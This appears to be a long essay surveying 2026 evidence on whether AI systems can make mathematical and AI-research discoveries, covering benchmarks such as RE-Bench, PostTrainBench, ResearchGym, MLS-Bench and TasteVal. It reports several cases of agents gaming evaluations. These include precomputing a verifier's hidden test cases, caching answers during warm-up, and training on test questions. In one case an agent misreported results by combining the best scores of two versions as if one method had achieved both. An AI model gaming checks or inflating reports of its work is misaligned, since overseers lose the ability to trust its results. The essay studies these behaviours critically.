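Results on many problems are more informative than one famous result, which could reflect an unusually good match between a problem and a model's strengths. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), dozens of open problems were solved within a few months, a wave with no precedent in the history of science. One of the results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof while working with the company's internal Claude models.

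The wave of results includes some that people produced with heavy AI assistance and some that AI systems produced alone, so its size doesn't measure how often AI systems worked without help.

One might reasonably suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, since a single counterexample disproves a general claim and an AI system can try a great many candidates. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a now-famous disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

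Counterexamples were a minority, however, in OpenAI's large release of October 6, 2026, which covered most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the release's 372 problems, or 21%. They report that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made at least some progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. The results included 90 problems from a list of the top 500 in mathematics, although AI systems had compiled the list.

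A success rate of 9% is very useful when attempts are cheap and the successes can be identified. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost of a result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000, including the failures.

Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had to judge whether the other 58% were ready for release without a full machine check. By October 10 it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. The low number of withdrawals suggests that these models can carry out and review long arguments without the verifier that the AlphaEvolve loop requires to score each step.

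The techniques in these proofs were often old. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote that a favorite trick of his and two papers that used it appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a proof that starts from his own paper and gets past its limits with techniques that specialists in other areas probably knew. He also found a leap of intuition in the middle of the proof that the accompanying explanation didn't account for. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on a major result toward the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

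Many of the results therefore belong on the rung for combining known techniques. They are still discoveries because, as with FlashAttention, nobody had shown that the combination worked for the problem. The low rung doesn't mean the work was easy, since expert mathematicians had the same papers and had not found these proofs.

### Scored tests of AI research

Tests of AI research use the same arrangement, with a score in place of a proof. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven tasks, including making a program run faster on a chip, predicting how a model's performance changes with size, and building a language model from a restricted set of parts. Each participant received a working but poor solution, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to measure progress. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

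The researchers let an agent divide its time among many short attempts and counted only the best one. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, counting the best of several experts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the one they started with, but the agents produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and a few were excellent. On the chip program, agents beat all nine experts who tried it.

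These results are dated, since the agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they show that the propose-and-check loop lets a weak researcher turn many poor guesses into an occasional very good result. The experts gained more from extra time than the agents did.

On the test of training speed that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude's speedup rose from about threefold to about 52-fold in under a year. A skilled person needs hours to reach a fourfold speedup. On this kind of task, extra hours no longer give people the advantage they had in RE-Bench.

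A 52-fold speedup can come from many small improvements, without any single great idea. If each successful edit cuts the remaining running time by a tenth, about 13 edits give a fourfold speedup and about 38 give a 52-fold one. Claude may also have had some very good ideas, but we can't tell from the running time alone. It is therefore safest to classify this result as optimization toward a fixed score.

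*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom. It covers post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, one target skill, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip, but no starting code, training data or suggested method. The full test pairs four base models with seven skills. The table shows how scores, averaged over the four models, changed during 2026.

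| Skill | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6, March | TrainExplorer, November | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Writing code | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average, all seven skills | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

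The base models scored 7.5, but Rank and colleagues found that they reached 18.1 without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. This makes the March score less impressive than it looks beside 7.5. It also makes the progress from March to November larger, relative to what an agent has to add, than it looks in the table.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) attributes much of its gain to a better harness. Ordinary agents tended to start with a familiar training method and then only adjust it. They also changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which change had helped. The TrainExplorer harness gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers to choose strategies from and has it change one component at a time. GLM-5.2 averaged 39.0 in this harness, up from 31.7 in a general-purpose one. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2 in a general-purpose harness. The comparison doesn't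 include the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so the best agents available in November might well have scored higher.

This mostly involves combining known techniques, as the library makes clear. The agent has to judge which of other people's published methods suits a particular model and skill. It could invent a new training method to get a high score, but it doesn't have to.

### From proofs to training runs

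Success in mathematics need not carry over to AI research, because the checks there are much worse. A valid proof stays valid however many times someone checks it, while two runs of the same training method give different results. The number of repetitions needed to tell a real improvement from noise grows quickly as the improvement shrinks. If σ is the typical random variation between runs and δ is the size of the improvement, then a reasonably clear comparison takes about

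n = 8 × (σ/δ)²

runs of each method. An improvement half as large as the random variation takes 32 runs of each, and one a quarter as large takes 128.

Whether that matters depends on how much time and compute a run takes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where a record run takes 77 seconds, 256 runs would take about five and a half hours on one machine. A run the size of a company's core training run could be impractical to repeat even once. With 100 tries instead of 30,000, a system whose proposals succeed one time in 10,000 has only a 1% chance of finding anything. When each check takes a lot of time or compute, agents lose the main advantage they had in RE-Bench, and researchers who need few guesses do better.

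An improvement may also disappear when developers train a larger model. This partly happened in Anthropic's project on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, where the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Muon's gains did hold up, and developers now use it on models far larger than those in the speedrun. We can't infer much from two examples about how often small-scale gains survive. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing an idea at several sizes and scoring the trend, but this takes more compute. Trends can also be misleading. Kaplan and colleagues relied on one when they recommended models that were too large for the amount of training text.

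The score can also fail to measure what people want. In PostTrainBench, agents produced models that beat the developers' own versions at function calling, but those versions also had to be good at many other things. Rank and colleagues also caught agents taking shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.

This problem can arise in mathematics too. Pass calls the new matrix multiplication algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that nobody would use it on a matrix of any realistic size. It therefore won't speed up the training of language models, even though that consists largely of multiplying matrices. The exponent, which was the right measure for the mathematical question, is a poor measure of running time because it leaves out this overhead. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October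 results, though he expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas behind them.

Much AI research can nevertheless be checked, and efficiency work is the best example. A faster chip program must give the same output in less time, and both conditions are easy to test. A better optimizer must reach the same loss in fewer steps. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training code passed such a check and then saved time in production, so it avoided the problems of scale and misleading scores. Anthropic's view that most progress is incremental also suggests that much of it comes from work with fairly clear signs of success.

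Some past discoveries in AI were easy to check once someone had proposed them. FlashAttention computes exactly the same attention as the standard method, so timing it and comparing outputs would have been enough to show that it was an improvement. The Transformer beat earlier models on an existing measure of translation quality after only days of training. People had to think of both ideas without help from a score, but a system able to propose them could have learned quickly that they worked.

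Checkable tasks can also serve as training material. PostTrainBench has led several groups to build better harnesses, while *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes how to generate many similar tasks and train a model on the records of agents attempting them. The hope is that the model will learn the skill itself and depend less on the harness. If that works, agents should make better first guesses, which would help when they can run only a few checks.

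The reply is convincing for efficiency work, where the mathematical results are a good reason to expect discoveries. They are weaker evidence about the rest of AI research. A model can work through a long proof by reasoning alone, but no comparable theory would let it deduce that a training method will work on a model a thousand times larger, so someone has to run the experiment. The propose-and-check loop is least suited to ideas that lose to the baseline on small models and win only on large ones, since a system that keeps what scores well in small-scale tests would discard them early.

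## Whether high-scoring research agents invent new methods

In tests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent can earn the same score by inventing a method or by combining and tuning existing ones. A high score may also come from exploiting a flaw in the test.

Researchers have several ways to tell whether an agent has invented a new method or implemented a known one. They can take a recent paper, delete its method from the code and see whether an agent comes up with anything as good. They can count an improvement only if it holds up on several datasets or model sizes, since tuning for one case often fails on the next. They can also measure how much a solution differs from what people have already tried, or read the winning code and classify it.

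### What the winning programs contained

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, summer 2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat 2.0. Seven tasks involved developing AI models, fifteen speeding up software, ten solving puzzles and four writing fast programs for graphics chips. For each task, the agent had between two and twelve hours to improve a correct but deliberately poor program. A verifier then scored its work from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution. Each model tried every task three times in the same harness, Claude Code, for a total of 756 runs. The evaluation cost about $100,000 in model time.

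Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the lowest, 0.502. If we count only the best of each model's three attempts, the gap between the top and bottom models shrinks from 0.237 to 0.122. The weaker models could often reach a good solution, but less reliably.

Li and colleagues also scored three parts of the process. The table gives the results for four of the models.

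| Model | Average score | Best of three | Framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |

Framing is meant to capture whether the agent pursues good directions. It follows the agent's best score so far over 20 rounds of work and gives equal weight to the early, middle and late rounds:

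framing = ⅓ × (average over rounds 1–5 + average over rounds 6–10 + average over rounds 11–20).

The framing score favors agents that know a good approach from the start, and a method invented slowly would count as poor framing. An agent that reaches 0.6 in the first round and stays there gets a framing score of 0.6, while one that scores zero for ten rounds and then jumps to 0.9 gets only 0.3, although it ends with the better program.

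Execution is the share of rounds in which the agent delivers a program that runs correctly, with deductions for failed builds along the way. One failed build cuts the credit for a round to 0.85, and four or more cut it to 0.5. All seven models scored well, between 0.880 and 0.967.

Feedback control combines how much of its best score an agent keeps at the end with how quickly it recovers after a change makes things worse. A full recovery in the next round can earn full credit, while one that takes two rounds earns at most half. Gemini's high figure is weak evidence of good recovery because its runs averaged only 2.5 scored rounds, which left few chances for a change to make things worse. Across all seven models, feedback control was lowest on the model development tasks, at 0.743, although execution was highest there. The agents easily made changes that ran but had trouble keeping their improvements.

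Remembering earlier attempts usually helped. Li and colleagues stopped runs near the midpoint and erased the agent's memory and notes, leaving only its code. For six of the seven models, the next version was worse on average than when the agent kept its memory. But memory could also stop an agent from using a better method. On one task, DeepSeek tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and abandoned it. The copy whose memory was erased tried the algorithm again, got it working and overtook the original.

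None of these scores depends on whether an idea is new. To check for novelty, Li and colleagues took the best of the three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories based on the code changes, the edit history and the agent's journal. People then reviewed every solution it had labeled as novel.

The largest group, 111 solutions (44%), combined several known techniques. Another 16 used evaluation shortcuts, and only three were still labeled novel approaches. The remaining 122 did things like tuning settings, changing the training data or replacing a slow algorithm with a textbook one.

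The three novel solutions came from three different models:

- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares two numbers without any spare bits to hold intermediate results. It combined Fredkin gates, which swap two bits when a third is 1, with a standard way of writing logical functions.
- Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. Its program estimated how the contents were moving and shifted the previous frame to match, so that it had only the remaining differences to work out.
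- LongCat 2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits in its weights as possible. The usual method searches for sensitive weights one by one. LongCat identified a few bits, in the layers that rescale signals, that act as a chokepoint for the whole network.

In each case the parts were familiar, and the new element was an insight about the task. That can be enough for a discovery, as it was with FlashAttention, but there are reasons for doubt here. Video compression has long relied on shifting earlier frames, so Kimi's idea was new only relative to the usual methods for its task. The judge's instructions also gave an example of a novel reformulation: turning a bit-flipping attack into an analysis of which weight makes the network collapse. This is so close to LongCat's solution that the example may have primed the judge to accept it.

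### Shortcuts that score like breakthroughs

Evaluation shortcuts raise the score by exploiting the test, and in this sample they outnumbered novel approaches by more than five to one. On one task, agents had to count the edits needed to turn one string into another, for a million pairs of strings. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how the verifier generated its random pairs and wrote a program that recreated them all during the warm-up, calculated the answers and looked them up once the timer started. It got a perfect score, but the trick works only on that test.

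GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16 shortcuts, and those eight made up 22% of its best solutions. It also had the second-highest score when only the best attempts counted, and shortcuts may account for part of that score. Taking the best of three attempts probably makes shortcuts look more common than they are, because a successful shortcut tends to outscore a legitimate solution from another attempt.

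An agent can also carry a shortcut from one task to the next. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had agents write down lessons from one task and use them on others. Gemini drew the lesson that it could imitate a computation without doing it. On a task that involved calculating digital fingerprints quickly, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the calculation itself had not improved.

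Some shortcuts are harder to spot because they look like research results. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 that was working on matching images with text. One version of its program found the right text for an image 79% of the time but almost never found the right image for a text. Another version did the reverse. The agent reported the better score from each version as if one method had achieved both, which would have been a strong result. The researchers caught this when they checked the submission, and threw out the score.

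Reconstructing a hidden random-number generator takes ingenuity, and nobody gave the agent that approach. In a loose sense, the agent discovered something about the verifier. This is more a reason to distrust high scores than to think agents lack imagination.

### Competing with the best human methods

In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues tested for discovery by taking five 2025 papers that leading conferences had singled out for praise and removing each paper's own method. They kept the data, evaluation code and rival methods. An agent running GPT-5 then had 12 hours, one chip and $10 worth of model use to find a better method, and it ran three times on each paper. Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest method provided, and the agent produced valid results for just 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks.

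The one success was on a task of explaining which moments in a time series led a model to its prediction. The agent gave credit to moments that widened the gap between the model's chosen answer and the alternatives, then averaged over noisy copies of the data and smoothed the result over time. On one of two measures, this scored 0.589, well above the withheld method's 0.463. On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the withheld method at 0.602 and the best supplied method at 0.573. It beat the withheld method overall only when the researchers averaged the two comparisons. They considered the agent's method new, although averaging over noisy copies is a known technique.

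A follow-up experiment suggests that a lack of good ideas wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers described the core idea of the withheld method to the agent without giving it any code, and it still failed to beat the supplied methods on any of the five tasks. In one case its plan described the idea correctly, but the code meant to generate training data never produced any. An agent can therefore fail on ResearchGym because of poor engineering, even when the idea is good.

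But the agents' own ideas were very repetitive. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, the agents proposed methods that had different names but all added a small set of weights and penalized changes to anything important. The instructions encouraged them to search the literature for inspiration, but they rarely did.

MLS-Bench, the set of 140 invention tasks described earlier, requires each new method to work in more than one setting. Lyu and colleagues drew the tasks from 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics and forecasting. In each task, the agent can change one part of a system, such as the optimizer, and receives the full code of at least three strong methods designed by humans. The researchers then test the agent's method in at least three settings, which may be different datasets or model sizes.

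On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50, and an agent can go higher. The score for a task is the geometric mean of its scores in the K settings:

task score = (S₁ × S₂ × … × S_K)^(1/K).

A method that scores 80, 80 and 5 in three settings has an ordinary average of 55 but a geometric mean of about 32. A method that scores 40 in all three does better, so an agent can't make up for a very low score in one setting with high scores in the others.

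The best human methods averaged 42.6 on this scale. They fell short of 50 because no single method was best at everything. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, GPT-5.4 27.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 26.3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 23.2. Testing and revising raised Claude's average from 28.1 on its first attempts.

Agents beat the best human methods in some fields, which the overall averages don't show. Claude averaged 50.1 in optimization and theory, against 41.3 for the best human methods, and 45.6 in robotics, against 41.7. Gemini led in deep learning by 44.8 to 41.3 and was nearly level in language models. These results don't prove that the agents invented new methods. Lyu and colleagues fixed the settings that all methods share, such as training time, but let agents adjust settings specific to a method. An agent could therefore outscore the best human methods with a well-tuned version of a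 known one.

Experts who read the submissions found that Claude, the highest scorer, tended to tune methods carefully rather than redesign them. GPT-5.4 had the most structurally different ideas but tended to exaggerate their novelty. Gemini made the boldest changes but rarely gave a hypothesis for why they should work. Agents also tended to score higher when their code most resembled a high-scoring human method. This pattern was clearest in the three weakest models, which suggests that when they did well, it was mainly by staying close to a good example.

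### Novelty as a distance

Reading code by hand is slow, so some researchers try to put a number on novelty. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, score it separately from performance. If V(s) is the performance of a solution s, and V\* is the best performance anyone has achieved, the performance gain is

G(s) = V(s) − V\*.

For a solution that works, novelty is the distance to the most similar known solution h:

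N(s) = min D(s, h).

A solution that doesn't work gets a novelty of zero. To find each distance D, an AI judge compares two solutions on six aspects, such as their architecture and how they frame the problem. It scores the difference on each aspect from 0 to 4, and the researchers rescale the total to 0–100.

One task is to place circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known total is 2.635. Suppose an agent reaches 2.627, a gain of −0.008. The judge compares its method with four known solutions and gives 6, 11, 15 and 18 points for difference, out of a possible 24. Only the closest match counts, so the novelty is 6/24, or 25 out of 100. The four comparison scores are illustrative, but one agent in the study did have this gain and novelty. Another agent scored higher for novelty, at 50, but fell 0.43 short of the record.

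Zhang and colleagues collected 18 tasks and ran ten of them, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in three harnesses. No agent beat the best human result on any task. The most novel solution, rated 83 out of 100 for novelty, was for classifying images of cells. Its performance score was 0.09, compared with a human best of 99.76. On three tasks, the researchers also told one agent to be more innovative. Its performance fell on all three, while its novelty rose on two and fell on the third.

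A novelty score based on distance from known solutions depends heavily on which solutions the researchers collected. Because the score is the distance to the nearest known solution, adding another one to the collection can lower it but never raise it. InnoGym has between one and seven known solutions per task, so an agent could score high on novelty by using an old method missing from the collection.

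Bhushan and colleagues used a much larger collection of human solutions and found that agents were more novel than medal-winning humans but performed worse. They gathered between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions for each of ten machine learning competitions. They searched for the human solutions most similar to the agent's, and GPT-5 then rated the agent's novelty from 0 to 4. Solutions by a GPT-5 agent averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for gold medalists, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze. Only about 21% of the agent's runs performed well enough for any medal.

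Among the human medalists, more novel solutions tended to earn better medals, but the agent's solutions showed no such link. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 attempts that were among the most novel but performed badly. The agent usually kept refining the same approach, and the typical change in performance was zero. In one run on identifying diseases in cassava leaves, it found an unusual approach by its third revision, then got the same accuracy six times in a row without trying another approach.

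As a check, the researchers also rated solutions written for an entirely different competition. These averaged 2.39, the highest novelty score of all. The agent's solutions scored well below that, which shows they were more than random departures. The check also shows that a novelty score means little alone, because a solution can score high by addressing the wrong problem.

Another weakness of the comparison with medalists is that the human solutions came from people who submitted after the competition ended, when they could study everyone else's work. We would expect them to stay close to methods that had already succeeded, so the difference may reflect what they knew and wanted at that stage more than how inventive people can be.

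### Rare in these tests, or out of reach

The solutions from GLM, Kimi and LongCat, and the successful ResearchGym run, are evidence that agents can discover new methods, even if closer scrutiny rules some of them out. The studies are much stronger evidence that discoveries were rare than that agents can't make them, and several features of the tests would make discoveries rare even for a capable inventor.

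Agents have no reason to invent anything on many of the tasks. One task from Li and colleagues was to speed up a text search. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score by building an index of which documents contain each word, a textbook technique. Claude Opus 4.7 added about a dozen known refinements and got the same score. A new search method could not have scored higher and might well have failed. The researchers also classified only the highest-scoring of every three attempts, so they would have missed a promising new idea that scored lower than a well-tuned old one.

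The rate of novelty among human solutions is also unknown. If 1.2% of agents' solutions were novel, we can't tell whether that is low without knowing what share of skilled engineers' solutions would be novel on the same tasks under the same limits. Li and colleagues had an expert's solution for every task but didn't classify these for novelty. Even if they had, 36 solutions would have been too few for a reliable comparison, because if humans had the same novelty rate as agents, there would be a 65% chance that none of the 36 was novel.

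ResearchGym and MLS-Bench compare agents with exceptional results by people who had far more time. The five papers in ResearchGym came from a pool of 1,387 that conferences had singled out, and most researchers would also fail to match one of them in 12 hours. RE-Bench made a fairer comparison by giving experts and agents the same tasks and hours, but it measured performance, not novelty.

AI judges add uncertainty in both directions. Li and colleagues told their judge to label a solution not novel when unsure, and people checked only the solutions it called novel. If it wrongly dismissed 2% of the other 249, the true number of novel solutions would be about eight instead of three. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with people on only 11 sets of solutions, and the two agreed on nine. Bhushan and colleagues checked theirs more thoroughly, on 300 attempts, and found a correlation of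 0.73 between the judge and human raters. However, the raters judged how far an attempt departed from the agent's own earlier ones, which in Boden's terms is novelty to the agent. The comparison with medalists was about novelty to history.

Contamination, the recall problem described earlier, can only make agents look more inventive than they are, so it is a reason to doubt the few successes but can't explain why there were so few. It also limits how long some tests stay useful. ResearchGym used five papers from 2025 because they were unlikely to be in GPT-5's training data, but the training data of a 2026 model may well include all of them.

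Short budgets may explain some of the failures. MLS-Bench allowed 20 actions and three tests per task, whereas Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs to improve an optimizer. But when researchers gave models more time, it helped little. Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each of their tasks for another 12 hours, and most of these runs made no further progress. Lyu and colleagues tried larger budgets on a few tasks. Scores on the easy ones rose quickly but soon leveled off, and on a harder task, even the best attempt stayed below the best human method. When they ran a large search in the style of AlphaEvolve, scores held steady or rose in the settings visible to the system but fell in a hidden one.

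The harness matters too, though it's unclear how much it affects invention. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in six agent designs on 18 research tasks. A simple design, which keeps any change that improves the score, nearly tied for first with an elaborate one, and both did much better than the other four. Agents tended to do better when they moved further from the starting program, but not when they tried a greater variety of solutions. One design tried the most varied solutions but never moved far from the starting program. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that searches more broadly when it stops improving, and it beat all six.

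Li and colleagues found something similar when they had an AI system improve a harness. The new version prompted the agent to consider a larger change whenever progress stalled. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its program in a faster programming language. This standard technique raised its score from about 0.37 to 0.68. Overall, switching between three existing harnesses changed a model's best scores by at most 0.035. The novelty results cover only one of those harnesses, so we don't know whether another would have produced more new ideas.

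Even with these caveats, MLS-Bench is the best evidence of a real limitation. Agents had instructions to develop new methods, could see the best human work, and had room to score above it. Detailed explanations of the human methods and access to web search brought only modest gains. The models of early 2026 seem to have had trouble using their knowledge to develop new methods that worked.

This may no longer hold. None of these studies tested the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, and in two of them stronger models departed further from known methods. In the competitions, GPT-5 was considerably more novel than the smaller Qwen3-32B, whose novelty averaged 0.84, and on MLS-Bench, results followed the copied examples mainly for weaker models. Later models have also solved open mathematical problems by combining techniques in ways that experts had not. Researchers could test whether the same has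 happened in AI research by giving newer agents and skilled people the same tasks, time and chips, and having reviewers classify the solutions without knowing who wrote them. Telling a novelty rate of 1% from one of 5% would take roughly 300 solutions from each group.

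## Choosing which experiments to run

An agent can do useful research without inventing anything, but it still has to decide what to try. That takes research taste, the judgment of what deserves effort. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) compares research taste to mountaineering. Strategic taste is like picking the right mountain, and involves choosing a problem that matters or noticing an odd result worth following up. Tactical taste is like picking a good route, and involves designing experiments that tell rival explanations apart and reading the results correctly.

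In the sparse attention example, deciding that long documents deserve a project takes strategic taste. Running the project takes tactical taste, such as deciding whether to vary the number of tokens the model attends to or the rule for picking them, and whether a small drop in quality is a warning or just noise. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other, so a test of how well an agent picks its next experiment may reveal little about how well it picks problems.

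### How good choices save computing power

Suppose two researchers are trying to find a version of sparse attention that loses almost no quality. Both write perfect code, and every training run takes four hours on one chip. One succeeds after 10 runs (40 hours of chip time) and the other after 23 (92 hours). If both have a budget of 92 hours, the one who chose better experiments has 13 runs left for another question.

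The slower researcher could catch up with a chip 2.3 times as fast, since 23 runs would then take 40 hours. In this sense taste multiplies computing power:

effective experimental compute = taste × chip time.

A researcher can waste the 13 extra runs by running experiments whose results were predictable, changing two things at once and being unable to tell which one helped, or letting a run continue long after it has clearly failed. They might also get a lucky result and spend runs refining an improvement that doesn't exist.

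Better research taste is more like having a faster chip than having more chips. The researcher who needed 23 runs couldn't have started them all at once on 23 chips, because the later runs depended on the results of earlier ones. The multiplier also applies only to experiments. A company's core training run takes the same compute however well its researchers chose the method, so doubling taste doesn't double the pace of AI progress.

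### Experts and models with the same coder

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this multiplier for 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks and kept them private so that no model could have seen a solution. The tasks include choosing training text, training language models from scratch and predicting human preferences. The test covers only tactical taste because the researcher receives the problem and the score.

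In one task that they published but didn't use, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and its loss in each language counts equally. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, how strictly to filter out spam and in what order to train on the text.

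To keep coding skill out of the comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn had the same agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, carry out every experiment. The person or model under test described an experiment in words, and the coding agent built it, ran it and reported the numbers without interpreting them. If the description left out an important choice, the agent sent it back instead of filling the gap itself. Other models checked the messages in both directions to stop the coding agent from contributing research ideas and the person or model under test from dictating code.

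Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 chip and up to 120 hours in total. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. Most models made six attempts at each task.

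Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse, s:

compute multiplier = (expert's chip hours to reach s) / (model's chip hours to reach s).

If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours and the expert used all 40 hours, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes behind and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean across attempts and tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1, meaning no advantage overall.

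This comparison fails when a model is far from the expert's level, because a very weak model may never reach the expert's first score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with the closest reference by release date, which is GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0. They then convert the result to the expert scale, using models that can be compared with two neighboring references. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from such a conversion.

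The table shows some of the results. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
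| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

With a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took the best expert 40 hours. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ enormously between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its multiplier, which becomes 2.25.

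The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3.0 months after that (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), while final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend in the multiplier more than any one model's multiplier.

Both trends can hold because scores usually rise fast at first and then level off. If an expert improves only a little in the last 20 hours, a model that is slightly better throughout will pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 13% while the multiplier nearly tripled. The recent models therefore reach good results much faster than the experts, but their results are only a little better.

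### How far the result can be trusted

The comparison favors the experts in some ways. The human baseline is the best of two or more attempts, while a model's figure is the average of all its attempts. An attempt also cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a company could pay for about 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by an expert.

Other features favor the models. Experts had to work through a coding agent, which may have hampered people used to writing their own experiments. The checks sent back 5.6 descriptions per attempt for experts and 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the experts had left out details. This used no chip time, but it suggests that the format suited models better. Jaffe and Sherburn found that working alone made almost no difference to Opus 4.8's results, but they didn't test this with people.

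The tasks are also cleaner than most research. Each has a quick, reliable score, and a researcher can make progress on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favored the experts, who still had the scoring rule. Even so, a large part of the model's advantage may depend on having a good measure of progress.

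The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea partway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. It still did better than the experts on average, perhaps because the tasks were designed to have little noise.

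More thinking between experiments seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. In a harness that made it keep thinking while experiments ran, it often wrote down a numerical prediction for each result and a rule for when to stop a run. Good predictions save compute because a researcher who knows the answer can skip the experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation.

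TasteVal also includes a human comparison, which earlier studies of novelty lacked. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access sort 540 final submissions from the tested models by how much they departed from published work. It found no genuinely new components in these or in the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a technique. On tasks of this size, then, good human researchers also succeed mainly by combining and adapting what they know.

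### Detours in real research sessions

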